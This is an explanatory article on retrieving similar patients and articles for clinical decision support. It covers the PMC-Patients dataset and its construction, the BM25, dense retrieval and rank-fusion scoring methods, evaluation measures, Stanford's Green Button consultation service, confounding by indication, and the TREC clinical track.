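# Retrieving similar patients to support clinical decisions: methods, datasets, evaluation and privacy

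## What it means to support a decision with similar patients

Retrieval-based clinical decision support (ReCDS) helps with a decision about a patient by finding relevant research articles or similar patients. A clinician, or a program working for one, supplies a description of the patient. A search engine compares it with a large collection of texts and returns the closest matches in order. *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and PMC-Patients, a public collection of about 167,000 patient descriptions from medical journals.

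One of their demonstrations uses a two-sentence query about a 10-year-old girl. *PMC-Patients* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, prints the query in full. The girl has too few platelets, which help blood to clot. Blood and protein in her urine point to inflamed kidney filters, and her hearing is getting worse. Several relatives also hear badly. To a non-specialist, these can look like separate problems. The top result was the case of a woman with a mutation in the MYH9 gene, and a mutation in the same gene had caused the girl's illness.

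The gene codes for part of a myosin, a protein that helps cells move and keep their shape. According to *Rare inherited kidney diseases*, a faulty copy disturbs the release of platelets and may also damage the filter cells of the kidney and the lining of the inner ear. Kidney inflammation affects 30–70% of patients and hearing loss up to 60%, so many never show the full set of signs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the disease affects one person in 20,000 to 25,000, so most doctors will rarely, if ever, have seen it. The other four results included Alport syndrome, an inherited disease of the kidney and ear, and an immune disease of the kidney filters, both reasonable alternatives. The girl's doctors would have a short list of hypotheses that they could settle with a blood smear and a gene test.

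Zhao and colleagues chose this case and two others to illustrate the method, so it shows what a good result looks like but not how often good results occur.

### Summaries, reports and records

A *patient summary* is a short prose account of one patient's history, findings, treatment and outcome. A *case report* is a published article about one or a few patients, usually unusual ones. The girl's top result came from one such article, *Pathogenic MYH9 c.5797delC Mutation in a Patient With Apparent Thrombocytopenia and Nephropathy* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It describes a 46-year-old woman in Hangzhou whose doctors first diagnosed an immune disorder of the platelets and gave her a steroid for six months, without benefit. Later tests found kidney disease, hearing loss in both ears and the mutation, which her apparently healthy 23-year-old son also carried. The report also introduces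 the gene and discusses earlier research, but PMC-Patients keeps only the woman's story as the patient summary.

An *electronic health record* (EHR) is the full digital record that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. It is much longer and less tidy than a published case report. *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues, 2026) used 152,552 documents from the records of 4,267 Czech patients with breast cancer, about 36 per patient. Such documents cover ordinary patients whose cases journals have no reason to publish, though they were not written to teach other doctors.

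A system can search for other patients (*patient-to-patient retrieval*), research articles (*patient-to-article retrieval*), or passages in the patient's own record, such as an old scan report. Searching the patient's own record is easier because there are fewer passages to rank. *DR.EHR* (2025), which tests search both within one patient's record and across many, ranked only about 17 passages per query in the single-patient setting.

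A query that finds similar patients can fail to find relevant articles. When Zhao and colleagues searched the research literature for the girl with the MYH9 mutation, the top five articles were all about hearing loss. One dealt with brittle bone disease, one with newborn screening, and two with sudden deafness in people who had only one working ear. None of the titles mentioned blood or kidneys. This is probably because this kind of article search covers only titles and abstracts, which tend to stick to one topic, whereas a patient's story includes all the findings.

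### What counts as similar

The woman in Hangzhou was 36 years older than the girl and had first come to hospital with heavy periods and anaemia. She was a useful match because she had the same unusual combination of findings, which matters more than age in an inherited disease. If the question had been about a drug dose, the age gap might have made her useless as a match.

In 2019 the American Medical Informatics Association held a workshop on patient similarity, with participants from universities, biotechnology companies, the US Food and Drug Administration and cancer practices. The resulting paper, *Recommendations for patient similarity classes* (2020), states that there is no universally accepted definition and proposes four classes: feature, outcome, exposure and mixed. Navaz, El-Kassabi and colleagues explain them in more detail in *A Novel Patient Similarity Network (PSN) Framework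 Based on Multi-Model Deep Learning* (2022). Patients share *features* when they look alike at one point in time, for instance in symptoms and test results. They share *exposures* when the same treatments, or other influences on their health, are present or absent in both. They share *outcomes* when they reach the same endpoint. A mixed measure combines several of these, but the more aspects it includes, the fewer patients match on all of them, until no two people are meaningfully alike.

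Which kind is more useful depends on what the clinician wants to know. For a diagnosis, as with the girl, shared features matter most. The second demonstration by Zhao and colleagues is about choosing tests. A 94-year-old woman has fever, abdominal pain and gallstones that block her bile duct, along with an irregular heartbeat and a recent history of blood clots. Four of the five retrieved cases cover her more obvious gallbladder and bile duct problems. The fifth describes bleeding into the bile ducts, which is a danger for her because patients with clots and an irregular heartbeat often take blood thinners. The query does not mention blood thinners, so a doctor has to infer that she may be taking them to see why this case is useful.

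Treatment questions depend even more on exposures. The last of the three patients is a 57-year-old man with melanoma, a skin cancer, whose disease came back after eight years on a targeted drug and then grew again on an immunotherapy. His doctors need to find patients who had taken the same drugs and then tried something else. One retrieved patient had taken them, and doctors then gave the same kinds of drug a second time. However, the top result was a patient with melanoma of the eye and different mutations, and two others were mainly about side effects and complications of immunotherapy. All of these patients resemble the man in some way, but the search could not determine which similarities mattered because its only input was the patient summary, which did not specify whether the question concerned diagnosis, tests or treatment.

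A patient whose treatment is still undecided has no outcome to search with, so the clinician has to find cases by features and exposures and then see how they turned out. A handful of cases is weak evidence of how a new patient will fare. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* describes a tool for lumbar spine surgery that uses the 50 most similar earlier patients, a number that surgeons and computer scientists chose as a compromise between close matches and a representative spread of results. Even 50 outcomes do not show what effect a treatment had, because doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill people are. This bias, known as *confounding by indication*, makes a drug that they keep for the sickest patients look worse than it is. Case reports are also biased, because authors prefer to publish successes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this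 and count it as an advantage for their melanoma patient, since it steers the search towards treatments that worked. That is defensible if the aim is to collect ideas for a trial, but the reports would be a misleading guide to the man's chances.

Doctors do not always agree on how similar two patients are, even when told which aspect to compare. Zelina and colleagues worked with cancer specialists to define ten categories for comparing patients, including type of tumour, treatment, family history and side effects. Three clinicians then compared ten patients with five others each, scoring each pair from 0 to 10 in every category. Their scores agreed poorly on social history, allergies and side effects. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) between the best automatic method and the clinicians was 0.62 for type of treatment but only 0.05 for social history. These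 figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs, as the researchers point out, but the pattern makes sense because cancer notes mainly document treatment and contain little about how a patient lives.

### How a search ranks patients

Most systems begin with words. *BM25*, the standard keyword formula, gives each document in the collection a score for a query by adding up one contribution for every query word that the document contains:

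score = sum over query words of idf × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and Lavg is the average length in the collection. The factor idf gives rare words more weight. It equals the logarithm of (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5), where N is the total number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 155,000 patient summaries, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of about 7.3, and one that occurs in 50,000 gets about 0.7, so a single rare word can outweigh several common ones.

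The constants k₁ and b control how repetition and document length affect the score. Zhao and colleagues used 1.2 and 0.75, the default settings of the search engine Elasticsearch. With these values, one occurrence of a word in a document of average length gets 45% of the word's full weight, two get 63% and ten get 89%, so repeating "kidney" adds less to a summary's score each time. In a document twice the average length, a single occurrence gets only 32%, because longer texts are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

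This method found the MYH9 case for the girl, but the case also shows how crude the method is. Her query contains "cytopenia", while the report on the woman in Hangzhou contains "thrombocytopenia", which a plain keyword search treats as a different word. The query also contains "hematuria" (blood in the urine), and BM25 counts it as a match with the woman's case history, although the word appears there in a sentence stating that she had none. Other shared words, such as "hearing" and "proteinuria", are better evidence that the two patients are similar.

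*Dense retrieval* tries to match patient summaries by meaning, even when their wording differs. An encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system computes the embeddings for the whole collection in advance. When a query comes in, the encoder embeds it too, and the system scores each patient by the inner product of the two embeddings, multiplying them number by number and adding the results. With lists of only two numbers, a query at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 against a patient at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.18 against a patient at (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a doctor couldn't interpret any one of them alone.

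The encoder has to learn which texts belong together. Zhao and colleagues showed it a query patient, one patient known to be similar and a batch of others assumed to be dissimilar, and adjusted it to make this quantity small:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + sum of exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the inner product with the similar patient and each s⁻ the inner product with one of the others. The loss shrinks as the similar patient's score rises above the rest. After enough rounds, "cytopenia" and "thrombocytopenia" should end up as neighbours, at least if the training data gave the encoder reason to connect them.

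Encoders of this generation could process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many patient summaries are far longer, so Zhao and colleagues cut off the rest. Because case histories usually run in chronological order, the missing text is likely to be the treatment and outcome, which are needed to answer questions about treatment.

Keyword search and dense retrieval make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them. Their scores are not comparable: a BM25 score might be 35 and an inner product 0.75. *Reciprocal rank fusion*, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, ignores the scores and uses only the positions. Each document receives

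fused score = sum over the rankings of 1 / (k + rank)

and the system sorts by the total. Take k = 5, the value that worked best for patient-to-patient retrieval when Zhao and colleagues tuned it. A case that stands 3rd in both lists gets 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.250. A case that stands 1st in one list and 10th in the other gets 1/6 + 1/15 = 0.233. The case on which both methods agree wins, although neither put it first.

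The constant k controls how much weight a top position gets. With k = 0 the two cases swap places, since 1 + 1/10 is more than 1/3 + 1/3, and they tie at k = 2.6. Cormack and colleagues included the constant to prevent a single unusual ranking from moving its top result to the top of the combined list. They fixed it at 60 after a pilot experiment in which the exact value made little difference: their quality measure was 0.207 at k = 0, 0.215 at k = 60 and 0.210 at k = 500, compared with 0.202 for the best single system. For patient-to-article retrieval, Zhao and colleagues chose k = 100.

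### How to score a search

Researchers need queries with known answers to evaluate a search engine. For PMC-Patients, these answers come from citations between case reports, a shortcut with its own problems. Researchers commonly use four measures to score search results against the known answers. The table shows all four for one query patient who has two similar patients in the collection, ranked 3rd and 400th by the search.

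| Measure | What it rewards | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | An early first hit | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Precision at 10 | Many hits among the first ten | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| nDCG@10 | Hits among the first ten, more so near the top | 0.5/1.63 | about 0.31 |
| Recall at 1,000 | Few similar patients missing from the first thousand | 2/2 | 1.0 |

A test's result for each score is the average over all its queries, often multiplied by 100. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, describes nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) as a measure of the relevance of the first ten documents that gives more weight to relevant ones higher up. A hit at rank r in the top ten adds 1/log₂(r + 1), so the hit at rank 3 adds 0.5 and the one at rank 400 adds nothing. A perfect search would have put the two patients at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 +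 0.63 = 1.63. The nDCG@10 for this search is therefore 0.5/1.63 = 0.31.

The measures can respond very differently to the same change. If the first hit moved from rank 3 to rank 1, MRR would rise from 0.33 to 1 and nDCG@10 would double to 0.61, while precision at 10 would stay at 0.1. Precision at 10 is low partly because there are so few similar patients to find. With two in the whole collection, it can never exceed 0.2. The test queries of PMC-Patients have 2.7 similar patients on average, so even a perfect search could not average more than 0.27.

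Recall can make a search look better than it is in the opposite way, by counting patients however low they rank. The 1.0 in the table includes a patient at rank 400, and no clinician reads that far. Recall is still useful when a slower, more careful program reorders the first thousand candidates, because that program can only promote patients the first search found.

### Language models as readers

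Similar patients can also be retrieved for a *large language model*, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions and summarise documents. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means giving such a model retrieved texts to read before it answers, so that it can draw on cases that were never in its training data and a doctor can check the answer against them. Zhao and colleagues suggested PMC-Patients as a source of these texts. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), a more recent assistant, searches 36,000 cases for similar patients using a mix of keyword and embedding scores. Researchers hope that a model will learn from earlier patients roughly as a doctor does, but it may not. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model estimated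 cancer patients' risk of dying within 90 days. When the model was also given the discharge notes and outcomes of the five nearest patients, it ranked patients by risk less well than when it read each patient's own note alone.

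## Questions put to hospital records about similar patients, 2011–2021

In the 1980s, long before language models, artificial intelligence researchers developed *case-based reasoning*, in which a program stores solved problems, finds the one most like a new problem and adapts its solution. *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* (Koton, 1988) described CASEY, which applied this method to heart disease. In one example, the new patient was a 77-year-old woman and the closest stored case was a 67-year-old woman. The stored explanation included a thickened left heart chamber, based partly on a "strain" pattern on the electrocardiogram that the new patient did not have. CASEY checked a model of how heart conditions produce their signs, found two other signs of thickening in her data, and kept the conclusion based on those signs instead. If no stored case fitted, a slower program worked out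 an explanation from the model alone. According to Koton's *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations* (1988), adapting an old case gave the same solution with about a hundredth of the effort.

Adaptation also kept these programs small. Schmidt and Gierl explain in *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems* that any difference between two patients may matter, and an expert has to supply a rule for each one that does. In a Munich children's hospital's program for malformation syndromes, each case had between 40 and 130 features, far too many for such rules. Some designers therefore dropped adaptation and built systems that, like ReCDS, only retrieved similar cases and left the reasoning to the doctor.

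*Bringing cohort studies to the bedside*, a proposal for searching hospital records, traces the idea of consulting data on similar patients to a 1972 computer library of 678 lung cancer patients and a 1975 collection of more than 3,000 heart patients. Doctors used both to estimate a new patient's outlook, but staff had to build the collections specially. Once hospitals kept electronic records, they collected much of the same information during routine care.

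### The girl with lupus

*Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a 13-year-old girl who came to the children's hospital at Stanford in early 2010 with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. She was losing large amounts of protein in her urine, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antiphospholipid antibodies, which can promote blood clots. Anticoagulants would make a clot less likely but bleeding more likely, which was a concern because she needed a kidney biopsy. Her doctors found no study of children in her situation. According to Digitale (2011), writing for the hospital, Frankovich's colleagues thought the drugs were probably unnecessary but had little evidence for that advice.

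Frankovich searched the records of 98 children with lupus whom her division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. She looked for words such as "thrombosis", "nephrotic" and "pancreatitis" and read the sentences around each hit. Ten of the children had developed clots. The third column of the table below was calculated by subtraction from the published counts. The relative risk is the risk of a clot in children with the finding divided by the risk in those without it.

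| Finding | Clots among children with it | Clots among the others | Published relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 | 2 of 62 | 7.8 (1.7–50) |
| Heavy protein loss for over 60 days | 7 of 23 | 3 of 75 | 14.7 (3.3–96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 | 5 of 90 | 11.8 (3.8–27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 | 4 of 47 | 1.0 (0.3–3.7) |

The search took one clinician less than four hours, and the girl received anticoagulants within 24 hours of admission. She had no clot, and the drugs did not harm her. Frankovich and colleagues write that they "may never really know" whether the decision was correct.

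The estimates are imprecise because only eight children had pancreatitis, and the confidence intervals are very wide. For persistent protein loss, the raw counts give a risk ratio of about 7.6, roughly half the published one, and the article does not explain the difference. Either ratio still means the risk was several times higher, which is more than the girl's doctors had known that morning. A larger limitation is that the search estimated how often such children develop clots, but not how many clots anticoagulants would prevent or how many children would bleed on them. The four hours also exclude the time the division had already spent assembling the 98 records for a research project.

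### From a button to a consultation

Longhurst and two Stanford colleagues, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah, wanted to make such searches routine. In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014), they proposed an EHR function that would help clinicians use the pooled data of earlier patients when making decisions. It would support care "in the absence of gold-standard evidence" and show which questions most deserved a randomised trial. They warned that the US health privacy rule might need revision to allow it.

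Stanford Medicine's *On the button* (2016) illustrates the plan with an invented patient, Vera, a 55-year-old woman of Vietnamese descent who has asthma and newly discovered high blood pressure. Her doctor presses the button and, within minutes, reads how 25, 100 or perhaps 1,000 similar patients fared on different drugs. Shah acknowledged a weakness in the plan, asking, "What if you press the Green Button and nothing happens?" The more unusual the patient, the larger the pool of records has to be. Hospitals were reluctant to share their records, so he suggested that they exchange only statistical summaries.

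In 2017, Stanford set up a four-person team to answer doctors' questions using data from similar patients. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019), in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, argue that records are too incomplete and biased for a fully automatic answer, and that a doctor needs experts to set up the analysis and explain its limits. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) describe the service in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*. A doctor emailed a question, and a physician on the team discussed it with them and split it into population, intervention, comparator, outcome and timeframe. A data specialist turned these into search criteria and ran them on the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients or on two sets of insurance claims, covering 124 million and 53 million people. The result was a *cohort*, a group of patients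 who all meet the same criteria. BM25 and dense retrieval rank patients by similarity, whereas this search only includes or excludes them. If too few patients matched, the doctor could loosen the criteria during the first conversation. A data scientist analysed the cohort, and the team went through a written report with the doctor in person.

One doctor asked whether patients with slightly raised free light chains (antibody fragments in the blood) later develop blood cancer. The team defined "slightly raised" by exact laboratory limits, required a normal ratio between the two types of chain, and excluded anyone who had already had a blood cancer. That left 760 patients with raised results and 1,012 with normal ones. The patients with raised results were significantly more likely to develop a blood cancer.

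Fifty-three doctors sent the first 100 requests, and the team completed 83. The other 17 failed because data were missing, too few patients qualified, or the question did not fit the available methods. Half of the answers took five days or less, and Callahan and colleagues estimated the cost at about $550 each. *The Green Button Project* (Callahan, 2019) reports that the total had reached 150 by November 2019. Stanford later licensed the technology to a company, Atropos Health. Other automated services also followed, along with similar-patient tools from the record-system maker Epic.

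Most of the 83 answers contributed to research, with 52 guiding further studies and 17 becoming the basis of a publication, talk or similar work. Ten changed patient care, meaning the doctor said at the final meeting that they would treat a current or future patient differently. No clear action followed from 27. The original promise was to help choose a drug for someone like Vera, but none of the 29 consultations about the outcomes of approved drugs changed anyone's care, nor did any of the four that compared treatments for understudied groups.

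The consultations that changed care were often simple counts. One used about 16,000 results of a blood test, procalcitonin, and 29,000 blood cultures. Raised procalcitonin was not associated with bacteria in the blood, and the hospital stopped using the test to decide when to order a culture. Another consultation concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a rare inflammation of several nerves. Shah told Armitage (2021), in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments*, that the team had found more than 100 similar children who had been treated effectively with steroids, and that the doctors dropped a series of invasive tests as a result. The scientific paper describes 118 patients of similar age, the illnesses they had before and after, and treatments including steroids, antibiotics and painkillers, but does not compare how well these worked.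 The child improved on steroids and went home.

Nobody measured whether the service improved patients' outcomes, which Callahan listed first among the open questions. Of the 53 doctors who used the service, 24 came back, but they had all chosen to use it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it helped patients.

### When the better drug looks worse

The main objection to comparing treatments in this way is confounding by indication. Suppose that drug A is better than drug B for everyone, and that doctors know it is powerful and keep it mostly for severe cases. A hospital's records might look like this:

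| | Drug A: deaths | Drug B: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All patients | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

A doctor who sees only the bottom row will choose B, the worse drug for every patient in the table. Records from a larger hospital with the same prescribing habits would lead the doctor to the same wrong choice, with more confidence. One Stanford consultation found that people who used a breathing machine for sleep apnoea had more heart, nerve and hormonal complications than people who had surgery for it. The machine may be the worse treatment, but surgeons may also have preferred to operate on healthier patients.

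The usual solution is *matching*, which pairs each patient on A with an equally ill patient on B and drops those without a partner. The example yields 200 severe pairs and 200 mild ones. At the death rates above, 70 of the 400 matched patients on A die (17.5%) and 100 of the 400 on B (25%), so A now correctly comes out ahead. However, matching excludes 1,200 of the 2,000 patients from the comparison.

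With one characteristic this is easy. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics there are more than a million combinations, and most patients have no exact partner. The *propensity score* reduces them all to a single number:

e(x) = probability of receiving drug A, given the characteristics x recorded before treatment

In the example the score is 0.8 for a severely ill patient and 0.2 for a mildly ill one. In practice a statistical model estimates the score from the record, and the analyst pairs patients whose scores are close. Two patients with the same score may not be alike, since one may be likely to get A because of her kidneys and another because of his age. The method makes the two groups alike only on average.

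The Stanford team matched patients in two ways for every treatment comparison. The simple method used age, sex, length of record and year of entry. The other used a propensity score built from earlier diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. According to Callahan's 2019 figures, different matching methods led to the same conclusion 79% of the time.

Neither can correct for something the record does not contain. If severity were missing from the table above and the remaining characteristics were unrelated to it, every patient would have a score of 0.5, and the matched comparison would still show 25% against 16%. A doctor's impression that a patient looks frail often influences the choice of drug but may never be entered in a searchable field. Matching also fails when no similar patient received the other drug. If every severely ill patient received A, the records would contain no information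 about how such patients fare on B.

Callahan and colleagues tested how much error was left by running their usual analysis of Stanford's records on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier researchers had classified as unrelated. The analysis found a significant effect for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) in one set and 7 of 42 (17%) in the other. With their threshold, chance alone should produce about 5%, so most of these false alarms probably came from bias, unless the reference lists were wrong. They also repeated comparisons in the insurance data and reached the same conclusion for 68% of outcomes in one database and 74% in the other, which they liken to the 67–87% agreement between randomised trials. Agreement between databases is less reassuring than agreement between trials, because two databases can share the same bias, for example if doctors everywhere give a drug to their sickest patients.

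Some methods try to correct for hidden differences, but they replace one assumption with another. An *instrumental variable* affects which treatment a patient gets and has no other connection with the outcome. One example is perhaps a doctor's habitual preference for one drug. Such variables are hard to find, and nobody can fully check the second condition from the data. In *Prior event rate ratio adjustment produced estimates consistent with randomized trial*, Rodgers, Dennis and colleagues instead use event rates before treatment to correct the comparison afterwards, and they acknowledge that this also needs strong assumptions.

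### Patients whom no trial fits

Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials above studies of existing records, mainly because of confounding, and puts expert opinion at the bottom. A trial assigns drugs at random, so frail patients end up in both groups in similar numbers even if nobody has recorded who is frail.

Supporters of the Green Button accept this ranking of evidence but point out that evidence from trials is often missing. Trials tend to exclude people with several illnesses, and many questions are never tested in a trial. Longhurst, Harrington and Shah cite a figure of 19% for the share of cardiology guidelines that rest on randomised trials, and Stanford Medicine adds that those trials apply to fewer than one in five patients. Shah estimates that a trial-based guideline fits the patient in front of the doctor about 4% of the time, which looks like the product of those two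 figures. His estimate is probably too low, because it treats all recommendations as equally common in practice, and researchers tend to run trials on common problems. Still, the gap is real and has not been closing. Duke Health reported that the share of US heart recommendations with high-quality evidence fell from 11% to 9% in a decade.

When there is no trial, doctors have more need of other evidence, but that evidence is no more reliable. How far they can rely on hospital records depends on the question. The lupus search was done to find out how often something happened to a certain kind of patient, and for that even a small count from the records is better than colleagues' memories. It is much harder to determine which of two drugs works better, and an unmatched comparison can be worse than no answer. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* recommends showing such results next to guidelines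 and any trial evidence, and requiring stronger statistical support before suggesting an invasive treatment.

The Green Button proposal also included a way to get trial evidence from ordinary care. When the records cannot show which of two accepted treatments is better, the software could assign one at random to each consenting patient and track the results in the EHR. A team that included Philip Lavori, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, had already tried this with two insulin regimens for diabetes. Randomisation accounts for hidden differences between patients that matching misses, but the results come too late to help the first patients whose care raises the question.

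## How PMC-Patients was built, 2014–2023

Researchers outside Stanford could not see the records its consultation team searched, so they could not try other search methods on the same patients. Comparing methods fairly requires a *test collection*: a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and judgments of which documents answer which query. The most widely used one for clinical questions came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). From 2014 to 2016, competitors in TREC's Clinical Decision Support track received 30 patient narratives a year and searched for useful articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text medical papers.

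### Ninety patients

Roberts, Simpson and colleagues (2015) describe the first year in *State-of-the-art in biomedical literature retrieval for clinical cases*. Physicians at the US National Library of Medicine wrote ten cases for each of three questions: what the diagnosis is, which test to order, and how to treat the patient. They had to write the cases because, according to NIST's *Proceedings*, there was no reusable collection of de-identified records. Some of the material came from real hospital notes. For example, the physicians combined a woman of 62 and a man of 59, who both had trouble swallowing and were losing weight, into an invented 52-year-old man who smokes and drinks heavily, could at first not swallow meat and then not even liquids, and has lost 25 pounds. They left out the tests that the real patients had, because the competitors' articles were supposed to suggest those.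 In 2016 the organisers switched to real patients' de-identified notes, which NIST's *Overview* describes as terse and full of abbreviations and jargon.

The collection for 2014 held 733,138 articles, and a physician needed about a minute to judge one. Judging every article for all 30 patients would have taken one person more than 180 years of full-time work. TREC uses a shortcut called *pooling*. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, define the pool for a query as the documents that at least one of a chosen set of systems ranked within a certain depth. People judge only the pool, and the scoring treats every other document as not relevant. For example, with a depth of three, if one system returns articles A, B and C and another returns B, D and E, the pool contains five articles. If a sixth article, F, would have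 helped the patient, a later system that ranks F first gets no credit for it.

In 2014, 26 groups submitted 102 ranked lists that counted. The organisers pooled every article in the top 20 of any list, plus a 20% sample of the other articles at ranks 21–100. This produced 37,949 patient–article pairs, about 0.17% of all possible pairs. Physicians marked each pair as definitely, possibly or not relevant. Zhao and colleagues count about 113,000 judgments over the three years.

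Pooling works if the competing systems together find most of the relevant documents. Researchers disagree about whether old pools are fair to newer methods such as dense retrieval. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) reports that pools from traditional systems tend to underestimate neural ones. Voorhees and her co-authors tested this on a collection of news and government documents from 1999. They ran three neural systems and two keyword systems, pooled the results with old lists that had never contributed to the judgments, and had assessors read the 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them left the ranking of 134 systems almost unchanged. However, the 1999 pools were unusually thorough. They went down to rank 100 and included several searches that people had refined by hand, which found many relevant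 documents that automatic systems missed. The clinical track's pools were complete only to rank 20, so the result may not apply to them.

The judgments were also uncertain. Two physicians independently judged the articles for eight of the patients in 2014. On average, they agreed on only a third of the articles that at least one of them considered relevant. Their kappa was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a 25-year-old woman with fatigue, hair loss, weight gain and intolerance of cold, one physician judged 622 articles relevant and the other 131. Roberts and colleagues note that such disagreement is typical of medical search. It affects all competitors, though, and often changes the ranking of systems less than their absolute scores.

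The small number of patients was a more serious problem. In 2014, the best system's average score was almost 40% higher than the 12th-place system's, but the difference was not statistically significant because every system did well on some patients and badly on others. Suppose the difference between two systems varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference over n patients then has a standard error of 0.25/√n, which is 0.046 for 30 patients. With that many patients, the two averages must differ by about 0.09 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the actual gap was roughly 0.08. With 2,800 patients, a gap of 0.009 would be enough.

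Systems scored lower on questions about tests than on the other two kinds, but with only ten patients for each kind, Roberts and colleagues could not say whether such questions are harder in general. The 90 patients also represent only a small part of medicine, so a method that works for them may fail on diseases that none of them has.

One result from the track suggested a different source of data, case reports, which made up 4.0% of the articles in the collection but 20.4% of those that the physicians found relevant. Original research articles made up 74.3% of the collection but 52.2% of the relevant articles. The narratives resembled case reports, which may have helped searches find these reports, but the physicians still had to judge them useful for the patient.

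### Similar patients behind closed doors

Competitors in the TREC track only had to retrieve articles, and there was no public test collection for patient-to-patient retrieval. An earlier TREC track, in 2011 and 2012, had come closest. Its competitors had to find hospital visits that matched descriptions such as "adults under age 60 undergoing alcohol withdrawal". The organisers ended it because they had no large enough set of clinical notes that they could make public, and researchers can no longer use its data.

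Zhao and colleagues cite only two studies of similar-patient retrieval, both from 2010. Both used private records and private judgments, so nobody else could check their results or show that a new method did better. MIMIC, the largest public set of clinical notes, covers intensive care and doesn't label which patients are similar. Even with suitable records, somebody would have had to define similarity and apply the definition to a very large number of pairs.

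Using case reports avoided both obstacles. Journals had already published the patients' stories, and the reports' authors had usually discussed and cited similar cases. Zhao and colleagues could therefore rely on these authors' judgments of which patients were similar, and collect those judgments automatically from the reference lists.

### From 3.18 million articles to 167,034 summaries

The team started with 3,180,413 articles that were in PubMed Central on 7 January 2022 and whose licences allowed redistribution at least for non-commercial purposes. They did not restrict the search to articles that the archive labels as case reports, because a pilot study had turned up many good patient descriptions in other kinds of article.

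A program then went through the articles in three steps, using *regular expressions*, which are search patterns for text:

1. *Triggers* find the sections that may describe patients. One looks for phrases such as "Case Report" in section titles. Another looks for signs of several patients, such as "Case 1" or "The second patient", in subsection titles and the first sentences of paragraphs.
2. *Extractors* copy the text. If there is no sign of several patients, the whole section becomes one patient summary. Otherwise, the program cuts the section at each sign and turns every piece into a separate summary.
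3. *Filters* remove candidates that have fewer than ten words, contain more than 3% non-English characters, or do not give both an age and a gender.

For example, a section might open with a paragraph about a rare disease, describe two patients under "Case 1" and "Case 2" in two paragraphs each, and end with a short paragraph comparing them. The program drops the opening and uses the two "Case 1" paragraphs as the first patient's summary. The second patient's summary also includes the comparison, because the last piece always runs to the end of the section. The program never splits a paragraph, so two patients described in the same paragraph end up in the same summary.

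The triggers and extractors produced 198,846 candidates. The filters removed 31,812 of them, or 16%, which left 167,034 patient summaries from 140,897 articles. Each summary's identifier combines the article's number with the patient's position in the article, so anyone can trace a summary back to the original report.

Such rules are crude compared with a language model, but they take little compute to run on millions of papers and are easy to inspect. They copy the article's text exactly, so they cannot add a symptom that the article doesn't report. Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules after reading hundreds of case reports and refined them on 100 randomly chosen articles.

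### Citations as labels

The labels come from the citation records of PubMed, the main index of medical research. A citation counts in either direction, so it does not matter which of two articles cites the other. For a patient p in article a(p), the rules are:

- Another article is *relevant* to p (score 1) if a citation links it to a(p) and it contains no patient summary.
- It is *highly relevant* (score 2) if a citation links it to a(p) and it does contain one. The article a(p) itself also gets a 2.
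- Another patient is *similar* to p (score 1) if a citation links the two patients' articles.
- Another patient is *highly similar* (score 2) if both come from the same article.

Take an invented example. Report A describes two brothers with a rare kidney disease and cites R, a review of the disease that contains no patients. Two years later, report B describes a girl with the same disease and cites A. Report C describes a man who has it too. C cites R, but no citation connects it with A or B. For the elder brother, the rules give these labels:

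| Article or patient | Connection with the elder brother | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | His own report | Highly relevant (2) |
| Report B | Cites A and contains a patient | Highly relevant (2) |
| Review R | A cites it, no patients | Relevant (1) |
| Younger brother | Same report | Highly similar (2) |
| Girl in B | Her report cites A | Similar (1) |
| Report C and the man in it | No direct citation | None |

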